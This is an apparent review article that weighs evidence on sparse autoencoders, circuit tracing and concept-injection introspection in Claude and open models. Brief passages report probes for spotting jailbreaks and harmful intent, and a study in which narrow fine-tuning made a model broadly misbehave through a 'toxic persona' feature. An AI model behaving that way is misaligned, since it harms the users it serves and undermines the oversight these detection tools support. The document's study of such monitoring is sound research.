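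The steering results came from hand-picked features, but the claim about interpretability also rested on a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons. A Claude model was again the judge, and the features scored clearly higher on average. The researchers did not rigorously compare feature steering with other ways of steering a model. In a few case studies, they built alternative steering directions by subtracting the activations on one or a few negative examples from those on positive ones. These directions were hard to interpret and mostly failed to steer the model. The researchers warned that this showed little about how well such methods could work with more data.

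Two days later, a public demonstration let anyone talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude with the bridge feature turned up. It recommended spending ten dollars on the bridge's toll, answered a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day, and suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for the developer Willison's pet pelican. Willison (2024) called it "absurdly fun and weird" in *Golden Gate Claude*.

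Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That description fits the method, which altered one chosen feature and left the weights alone, but not the effects, since the bridge turned up in answers to most questions. Anthropic wanted an obvious effect, and the demo shows that the feature has one. It does not show that an SAE is the best way to find such a direction, because there was no version of Claude steered with a direction found by another method to compare it with.

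### Casper's predictions and the charge of overselling

Stephen Casper wrote down ten predictions about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 5 May 2024, two weeks before the paper. The page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* on the forecasting site Manifold lists them with their probabilities. The later ones generally required the SAE to beat ordinary methods at the same task.

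| What the next paper would do | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | Yes |
| 2. Steer the model with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes |
| 3. Give a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4. Fine-tune a model through its SAE better than standard cheap methods do | 20% | No |
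| 5. Use an SAE to remove unforeseen abilities that were absent from its training data | 20% | No |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| 8. Detect unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9. Train a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
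| 10. Make arbitrary edits that nobody had picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper (2024) scored the results in *EIS XIII* on the day of the release. An item with probability *p* earned 1 − *p* points if it happened and lost *p* points if it did not, so the expected score was zero. The three successes earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points and the seven failures lost 1 point in total. The overall score of −0.74 was below the expected score, so Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed.

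The negative score supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to. If the ten items were independent, Casper's own probabilities gave a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the last seven would happen, so some disappointment was fair. But the actual result, with the first three done and the rest not, was also the single most likely outcome, at about 25 per cent. The score reflects both how good the paper was and how Anthropic divided its work into papers. A member of Google DeepMind's team later made a similar objection to a second list of Casper's, saying that a good result on any one item would probably become its own paper.

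The post's more serious complaint was that Anthropic oversold its results. Casper called the experiments brilliant but thought that hand-picked examples fell far short of supporting claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The paper also left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, cases where a unit seems to have a clear meaning only because researchers looked at too few texts. Casper wrote that peer review normally limits such problems and that Anthropic did not take part in it. Casper also criticized the many promotional posts from the company and its staff around each release. These complaints led to the worry about "safety washing".

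Casper's readers defended the paper on several points:

- Some thought it unfair to blame Anthropic for a policy memo from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which treated the black-box problem as solved. The paper itself said that its training objective might not capture "the fundamental thing we care about". Casper called this basically fair, but still expected broad headline claims to feed such misreadings.
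- One reader argued that learning whether the method scales was valuable in itself, and that independent researchers could run the other experiments but not that one. The same reader would come round to Casper's view if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing robustness within a year.
- Another asked why steering did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen what to steer after seeing which features they had. A fair test would fix the list of edits in advance and compare the SAE with other ways of making them.

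The last reply was the most useful because it described an experiment that others could run. In August 2024, Anthropic also published tests of how interpretable its dictionary features were. Those tests measure whether a feature's label fits, not whether the feature works better than another tool.

The forecasting question was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June. A "yes" was hard to reach because it required five of the seven outstanding items in one year. The person who ran the question settled it by inviting counter-evidence rather than by searching systematically.

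### Do SAEs find structure in random networks?

If a method finds equally good "concepts" in trained and untrained networks, its scores cannot show that the trained network learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting version and with copies whose weights they replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance. Some of these copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. As a control, they also fed the trained model noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

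They trained SAEs on these networks with 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each. A large open model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of every feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether marks on tokens in sample texts were in the right places. The score runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also often reconstructed the two networks' activations similarly well. So a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

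This seems to contradict Anthropic's 2023 control, in which the scrambled network gave worse features. Heap and colleagues explained the discrepancy by model size. The random versions did score lower in small models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. They also found a difference that the standard scores missed. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract things. Anthropic's researchers had already noticed such single-token features by eye in their scrambled model.

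The finding is therefore stronger evidence against a common measure of SAE quality than against SAEs themselves. A feature that fires only on the word "file" can be explained easily and correctly, but it reveals nothing about learned computation. The critics also narrowed their claim. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a judgment of the method, while the present title is about metrics. The paper does not explain away the feature for faults in code, whose effects on Claude's output depend on what Claude has learned.

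*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 preprint by Korznikov and colleagues, randomised part of the SAE rather than the model. Its baselines kept some of the SAE at or near its random starting values and let only the rest learn. These half-random SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. On this data, the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 9 per cent of the true features.

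In that last result, the SAEs reconstructed the data well but found the wrong parts, which is the "Texan city" problem at scale. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a real model's activations, so the 9 per cent figure can't be applied to Claude. The half-random baselines are more troubling for defenders of the method, because these baselines were tested on real activations, with the same tests researchers had used to argue that SAEs work.

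### Do SAEs beat simpler tools?

Anthropic's own few-example comparison in 2024 had favoured SAE features over simple directions. Larger tests went the other way.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), peer-reviewed and published at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, compared ordinary probes with probes built from SAE features. An ordinary probe detects a property using all the numbers in an activation vector, while an SAE probe uses only a handful of SAE features. The researchers tested both on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including under conditions where they expected SAEs to help: few labelled examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They expected this because, if features correspond to real concepts, a probe built from them should be less easily misled by accidental patterns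 in the data.

SAE probes won on some individual tasks, but with 113 tasks and several methods, some wins will come by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested what happens when someone picks the best-looking method for each task on held-out data, and found that adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve the final result. They also tried using SAEs to find mislabelled data and misleading correlations. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods then achieved similar results. The team said it could not rule out uses on other tasks.

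In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues. The team tried to use probes to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. Probes on a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of message. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained new ones on chat data, which closed about half of the gap.

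The team then deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs as part of a wider change of strategy. It kept them as one tool among others and said they were not useless, but guessed that the field had invested too much in them. The team's result deserves weight because the team had good reason to want the opposite, having built and released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. However, the result is less independent of the ICML paper than it looks, since Nanda, who by then led the DeepMind team, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. The announcement that probably did most to reduce enthusiasm for SAEs was itself a lab's forum post without peer review.

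*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) responds to these results by arguing that probing was the wrong test. Someone who trains a probe for harmful intent already knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so its advantage should be in finding things that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic had made a similar case in 2024, saying that its researchers would not have guessed in advance that a feature for inner conflict mattered when Claude pretended to forget a word.

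The distinction fits most of the evidence, but the negative results still matter. Detecting deception or harmful intent was one of the safety uses that had made SAEs attractive, and a simple probe now looks better for this wherever labels exist. Discovery is also harder to test, because nobody can count the concepts that an SAE failed to find. The results so far are mixed. DeepMind's team found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing flaws in its datasets, but simpler tools matched such results in the ICML paper. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a better example of discovery. It used an SAE to study why training a model on bad advice in one narrow field made it behave badly in others. It found that a "toxic persona" feature had become more active, and that steering against this feature reduced the bad behaviour.

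In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford released *AxBench*, the test of steering that Casper had asked for. The paper, which ICML also accepted, compared ways of making Gemma models write about a given concept. A language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. One of the best methods for detecting concepts was also one of the simplest. It used the direction from the average activation on texts without the concept to the average on texts with it. Christopher Potts, one of the Stanford researchers, added conceptual objections in notes called *Methodological disaster zone*. Potts accepted that the pressure towards sparsity sounds reasonable, but questioned whether the result is faithful to the model.

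*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) defended SAEs against AxBench's results. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it, but that feature may have little effect on what the model writes. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. AxBench's results therefore partly reflected a poor way of choosing features. The paper does not challenge AxBench's other finding, that a user who can name a concept can usually prompt the model for it.

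Anthropic's own researchers have since worked on the same weakness, which is that some features don't steer the model as reliably as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner) uses a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether steering with it will work.

### What survived

Anthropic did not follow DeepMind in moving away from SAEs. Its circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 relied on a close relative of the SAE, which predicts a layer's output from sparse features instead of copying its input. Goel and colleagues write that the team "routinely" breaks activations down into dictionary features, such as those from SAEs, or into directions found by probes, the simpler tool that beat SAEs in several tests. In June 2026 Anthropic still called SAEs "a valuable tool". This continued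 use shows that people with full access to a frontier model find SAEs worth the effort, but it doesn't compare them with an alternative, and a team with years of work in a method may be slow to drop it.

The narrow claims of 2023 and 2024 have held up well. SAEs produce many features that people can label, outside researchers have found such features in open models, and the method scaled to a commercial model. Some features also change the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. Nobody has shown that the Golden Gate Bridge feature or the code-error feature was spurious.

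The broader hopes for SAEs have held up less well. Few researchers can now treat a high interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found the model's own concepts, or good reconstruction as proof that its dictionary is nearly complete. The hope that SAE features would detect harmful behaviour better than ordinary probes failed where researchers tested it. Anthropic had never quite made any of these claims and had warned against some of them, but readers of a release that announced "high-quality features" related to deception and biological weapons could easily have expected them to be true.

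Anthropic's paper has changed too, at least in its opening. The web version of May 2024 opened by reporting that the method had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, and gave its fullest account of the limitations near the end. The arXiv version, published two years later, has an abstract that ends with the admission that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

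## Can outsiders repeat a finding about a model they cannot open?

Outsiders could test sparse autoencoders because the method works on any network whose weights they can download. A finding about Claude itself is harder to check because Anthropic keeps the model's weights and training data private, and the code for an experiment may come out months after the paper or never. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an Anthropic paper on introspection but noted that they could not replicate it directly because nobody outside Anthropic has access to the model.

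Outsiders who cannot open a lab's model can rebuild the method from its published description and try it on an open-weight model. If it works there, the original result is unlikely to come from a mistake in the lab's private code, and the effect is not unique to one company's model. This makes the lab's claim about its own model more plausible but does not confirm it, because two models can behave alike for different reasons.

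A failed replication is harder to interpret than a successful one. The original finding may be wrong, or the outsiders may have picked an unsuitable layer, prompt or steering strength. The open model, which is usually much smaller, may also lack an ability that Claude has. A lab can always offer this last explanation, and outsiders cannot test it, so a failed replication seldom refutes a claim about a closed model. Outsiders can challenge the claim more effectively by showing that a trivial cause produces the same result in an open model. The lab then has to show that this cause is not at work in its own model.

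### How circuit tracing works

Anthropic published two circuit-tracing papers in March 2025. One explains the method, and the other applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers build a more readable substitute for the model, draw a diagram of how the substitute reaches one answer, and then test the diagram on the original model.

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's activations separately. To make the substitute, the researchers train transcoders, the relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP's output from its input. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, the features *a* at one layer help to predict the MLP output *y* at that layer and every later one. For the third layer:

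ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Each matrix *D* holds the directions that one layer's features write to another layer. Replacing the real MLP outputs with these predictions gives the replacement model.

The replacement model makes mistakes, so its answers often differ from the original's. For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers build a "local" replacement model, which adds a correction for every mistake and copies the original's attention pattern. These corrections guarantee that its output matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

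The diagram, or attribution graph, has a node for each input token, each active feature, each correction (an "error node") and each likely output word. The strength of the connection from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

strength = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Here *a* is how active the source is, *d* is the direction it writes and *e* is the direction the target reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "Dallas" feature has an activation of 6 and that the product of *d* and *e* is 0.5. Its connection to the "Texas" feature then has a strength of 3. If a "state" feature adds 1 and the error nodes add 1, the total input to "Texas" is 5, and a fifth of it comes from computation the graph doesn't explain. Software removes the weakest nodes, and the researchers usually group similar features by hand and label the groups.

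The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers still have to check it on the original model. They suppress or add a group of features and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The swap of Texas for California was one such check.

Anthropic estimated, based on its own researchers' judgement, that the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts. The estimate therefore measures how often an explanation satisfied those researchers, which may differ from how often it was right.

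### Circuit tracing on open models

Later in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind, the non-profit EleutherAI and Decode, which runs Neuronpedia, described their replications in a joint post (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues). They reported reproducing many of the original findings, though with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme had written one public library for the method, EleutherAI had independently written another, and Goodfire had built its own version. Since there were three implementations, a bug in Anthropic's code is unlikely to explain the results.

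The Dallas example worked on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Features for Texas became active first, followed by features for saying "Austin", but the graph also showed shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Researchers also used the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model from Meta, to study sentence fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and changing these features changed how the model continued the fragments.

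Anthropic's claim that the method can find working circuits in language models has therefore held up fairly well. Its claims about particular circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku have gained less support. The joint post calls the behaviours in small models less "exciting" than those in Haiku, and a graph of a two-billion-parameter model cannot show how Haiku plans ahead or avoids inventing an answer. Several researchers who worked on the original papers also helped write the post, so it is weaker evidence than a replication by sceptics would be.

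Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* was a harder test of the method, because other researchers had already worked out much of the answer. The task was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and two colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, does this. They found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it.

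Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with about 590,000 features in all, and drew a graph for that one prompt. It then tested the most influential features on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years. The method succeeded in finding features that promote larger numbers, though nobody had set it up to look for them. But these features worked differently from the neurons. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers, especially those over 60, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature worked only for starting years from 1706 to 1714. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

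These differences might come from using a single prompt, since the 2023 study combined many. They might also come from the transcoders, whose training rewards narrow features, just as an SAE's can reward one "Texan city" feature over two separate ones. Lindsey and colleagues described a similar problem with addition. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show something like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. The joint post describes this as transcoders "shattering" the model's geometry. It also warns that a graph shows how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds in general, and that error nodes are often too prevalent for anyone to trace the important circuits.

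### Injecting a thought into Claude

Circuit tracing is a method, so using it successfully on another model directly supports the claim that it works. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) examines whether Claude can accurately report on its own activations. Because its claim is about what Claude can do, results from other models are less direct evidence for it. The paper came out on the Transformer Circuits Thread in October 2025 and on arXiv the following January.

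Asking Claude what it is thinking proves little, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts and it can imitate them. Lindsey therefore put a known concept into the activations and checked whether Claude reported it. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The injection is ordinary steering, which adds the resulting vector to the activations at one layer with a chosen strength.

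Before each trial, the experimenters told Claude in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind. They then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. They counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported detecting a thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because injecting a concept makes a model talk about it even if the model detects nothing, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words.

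With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Without this control, the 20 per cent would mean little, since a model that often answers "yes" will sometimes be right. The true false-positive rate may still be above zero. A rate of 3 per cent, which is far below 20, would produce no false claims in 100 trials about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

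Lindsey also tested whether injections simply make Claude say "yes" more often. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer is normally "no". In another variant, the prompt invited Claude to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. The success rate in this variant was 18 per cent.

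Lindsey concluded that current models have "some functional introspective awareness", but stressed that it is unreliable and that its mechanism could be shallow. When the prompt asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspective awareness.

### Does the effect appear in other models?

Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, followed Anthropic's procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and also got 20 per cent. The exact match is probably a coincidence, but the result shows that the effect does not need a model of Claude's size.

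The blogger Theia Vogel tried a stricter design in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025). Vogel injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, only while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply. Vogel then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The model could not infer the injection from the fixed reply, because Vogel had written it, and the vector could no longer affect the answer directly. The model could rely only on traces stored while it processed the earlier text.

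The model's answer was that there was no injected thought. But Vogel looked at the probabilities behind the answer and found that injecting "cat" had raised the chance of "yes" from 0.15 to 0.52 per cent. Vogel then added to the prompt a text that explained how a transformer could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Anthropic's paper. The injection now raised the chance of "yes" from 0.76 to 53 per cent. With meaningless filler of the same length instead, the injection raised it to only 4 per cent.

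Vogel joined a research group at Charles University and, with three colleagues, expanded the work into a paper, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). They tested nine concepts on the same model with 24 prompts, and also found the effect in smaller tests on two larger models. The explanatory text raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-72B, but in Llama 3.3 70B accuracy fell from 75 to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

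Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, returned to a design closer to Lindsey's, in which the injection continued while the model answered. They used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Study | Model | Detects the injection | Detects and names it | Claims one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
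| Vogel | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, "cat", explanatory text | 53% | – | 0.8% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Same model, nine concepts, explanatory text | 39.9% | – | 0.8% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates can't be ranked against each other because the studies measured them differently. Vogel and the Pearson-Vogel group both measured the model's probability of answering "yes", while Lederman and Mahowald counted written answers and left out incoherent ones. Their control samples are also small, and a model that makes false claims 9 per cent of the time could make none in 30 trials. Still, several teams have now seen models report real injections much more often than injections that never happened.

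A single failed replication can be misleading, as results from Qwen2.5-72B show. Singh and colleagues did not reproduce the effect in this model, which almost never reported an injection in any condition. Pearson-Vogel's group also found weak detection, with 55 per cent accuracy, when the prompt included no extra document. When they added any one of five documents, including one about gardening, accuracy was between 79 and 94 per cent. A team that used only the prompt without a document could reasonably have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

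### What causes it?

A model may answer "yes" because the injection has confused it. In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet (2025) steered the 22-billion-parameter model Mistral Small and easily reproduced the effect. But when Godet asked the steered model whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3, its answer shifted towards "yes" by a similar amount. Godet concluded that in small models the effect was noise.

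Lindsey had tested unrelated questions too, but had counted how often Claude answered "yes". Godet measured the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". If "yes" is extremely unlikely to begin with, an injection can multiply its odds many times without the model ever answering "yes", so counting answers would miss the effect.

Vogel's published numbers allow a rough check of this objection. With the explanatory text in the prompt, the "cat" injection raised the probability of "yes" on unrelated questions from about 0.001 to 0.005 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 5. On the question about injected thoughts, the probability rose from 0.76 to 53 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 150. For the "bread" injection, the factors are roughly 3 and 33. Godet was therefore right that injections push unrelated answers towards "yes", but in this model that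 push is too small to explain the main result. It could explain the smaller result obtained without the explanatory text, where the odds rose by a factor of only 3.5.

Godet then devised a test in which saying "yes" doesn't help. *Introspection via localization* gives the model five sentences, one of which carries an injection, and asks for that sentence's number. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Gemma 3 27B was right in 98 per cent of 50 attempts at its best layer, and even models with a few billion parameters did better than chance. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, its answers no longer pointed to the injected one. Godet now concluded that small models can introspect. However, a reader ran further controls on Qwen 2.5 14B and found that the model located the injection at least as well when asked about abstractness as when asked about injected thoughts.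 The model can evidently tell which sentence is odd, but it may not represent the oddness as an injection.

A later forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, tested a more precise version of the confusion theory on 14 open models. The theory is that an injection makes a model less certain of any answer, so a firm "no" moves towards "yes" and a firm "yes" moves towards "no". This pattern held fairly well across questions. On average, the injection moved answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than answers to factual questions. But the models differed widely in both directions, from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one, so the average does not show that every model behaves this way.

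The same post reported a test of whether models recognise which concept has been injected. The question named one concept, such as oceans, and the injected vector represented either that concept or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

Lederman and Mahowald offer an explanation that fits this result without dismissing detection. They argue that the models can tell that something unusual has happened but not what it is. If a model then names the right concept, this is because steering makes it talk about that concept. Three of their results support this:

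- Wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen3-235B made 4,733 wrong guesses, and about three quarters of them were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.
- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average at one layer. This is what one would expect if steering took time to overcome the default guess.
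- When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.

Some of Lindsey's own data also suggest this. Random vectors, which represent no known concept, led Claude to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, though only at high strength. The words it named had no visible pattern. When a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals reported thoughts that nobody had injected, its most common answers included "apple". Lindsey's success rate of 20 per cent counts only trials in which Claude both detected the injection and named the concept. But the injection continued throughout the answer, so the rate could combine real detection with naming caused by ordinary steering.

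Pearson-Vogel's group has evidence that some information about the concept survives. After removing the injection, they asked their model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine, so that a tendency to say "death" would not by itself produce the right number. The model's choices, read from a late layer, carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the answer. Guessing would give 0 bits and perfect choices log₂ 9, or about 3.17. The model nearly always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of an injection can persist and affect an answer without the model recognising them as such, and Pearson-Vogel's group accepts this.

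Lederman and Mahowald's controls also exposed problems with their own work. At many layers, steered models were as likely to report a thought in another model, about which they had no evidence, as in themselves. At one of the more favourable settings, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29 per cent of its coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often, so the researchers still believe the effect is genuine at some layers.

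An earlier version of the paper presented the gap between the model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of "direct access" to internal states. The researchers then noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they used an equally long prompt about the model itself, the model also reported fewer injections, so they withdrew the interpretation and explained why in an appendix. They could find this confound because they could run new prompts on a model whose activations they controlled, which outsiders cannot do with Claude.

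### A mechanism in Gemma

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit behind detection, using 500 concepts and working mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic were co-authors, so the study is not an independent replication. But it appeared in the ICML 2026 proceedings, and others can repeat it because the model is open.

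Researchers found that Gemma answers "no" by default, and that injections can switch this default off. Certain features in later layers, called gates, promote the answer "no" and are most active when nobody has injected anything. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, each respond to particular kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. When the gates are suppressed enough, the model can report an injected thought.

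Interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they set the gates to the activity seen during an injection but injected nothing, reports of a thought appeared in up to 25 per cent of trials. Changing small groups of evidence carriers had little effect, so the account of their role depends more on correlations and on the combined effect of many features.

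Macar and colleagues also tested whether some vectors merely push the model towards "yes". If a vector did only that, reversing it should push the model towards "no". But for 23 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the two concepts and when they subtracted it, which a simple push towards "yes" cannot explain.

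Training also affects whether a model can tell if there was an injection. The base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, claimed to detect an injection about 42 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, this ability appeared only after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. A model's ordinary answers may also understate what it can detect. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

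This and Godet's localization test make it hard to dismiss the effect in Gemma as a general bias towards "yes". No one knows whether Claude has the same circuit. The study relied on transcoders to find the features, so it shares some of circuit tracing's weaknesses, but the researchers checked the main steps by changing Gemma itself.

### Is it introspection?

Researchers who agree on all these measurements could still disagree about what to call the ability. Lindsey's definition sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on that state. The state must influence the description internally, without the model working out the answer by reading its own words. Finally, the model must represent being in that state before reporting it, which Lindsey calls a metacognitive representation. The paper gives only indirect evidence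 for this last condition, which Lindsey acknowledges is an important limitation.

The last two conditions are especially important. As *Introspection or entropy?* points out, a thermometer gives an accurate reading that depends on the state of its sensor, but nobody thinks it introspects.

Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its internal states as its own, as a person can notice that they are guessing, and not only that its reports depend on those states. Their counterexample is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in this sense. Gemma's gates are more complicated, since Macar and colleagues ruled out the size of the vector as the explanation. But a circuit that switches off a default "no" when something unusual happens could still be detecting anomalies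 without representing them as the model's own states.

Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition to find out what the models' reports depend on. They left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. A model that specifically detects injections should not confuse the two cases. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified the gaslight trials as injections. They still could not reliably tell the cases apart when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer. Gemma 3 27B also failed this version.

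This suggests that the models detect something odd about their state and then accept the explanation that the prompt offers. It fits well with a result from the Pearson-Vogel group, who found that Qwen detected the change about as well when they falsely told it that they had retrained its weights towards a concept as when they described the injection correctly. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models cannot introspect, and they accept that a model might pass the gaslight test without monitoring itself.

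Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a different standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Concept injection fits the spirit of this standard well when the vector is gone and the visible text is identical in both conditions, because someone who sees only the text cannot tell the conditions apart. Pearson-Vogel's group uses "introspection" in a similar sense and says that "intervention reporting" would also describe its finding. Despite their doubts about naming, Lederman and Mahowald write that open models "seem able to introspect".

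Lindsey's phrase "functional introspective awareness" is defensible under a modest definition, but many readers will take it to mean something closer to what Singh and colleagues require. More replications on open models can show which meaning the evidence supports, but they can't settle which meaning is right. The most useful experiment missing for Claude is probably the gaslight test, which would ask it to distinguish an injected concept from an obsession induced by a prompt. Lindsey showed that Claude can copy out a sentence while naming a concept injected over it, so it does not simply mistake an injection for text, but that experiment did not test whether it can make this distinction. The gaslight test would need little more than an extra prompt, but only Anthropic can inject the vectors needed for the comparison.

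## What happened when a lab arranged its own outside review?

Outsiders who want a new experiment on Claude's activations have to ask Anthropic for it. Two neuroscientists did so in May and June 2026. Anthropic had sent them a draft of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and 15 colleagues, and Gurnee's team added several experiments before the paper came out on 6 July. Anthropic published the neuroscientists' assessment with the paper, along with two others it had invited.

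### Global workspace theory

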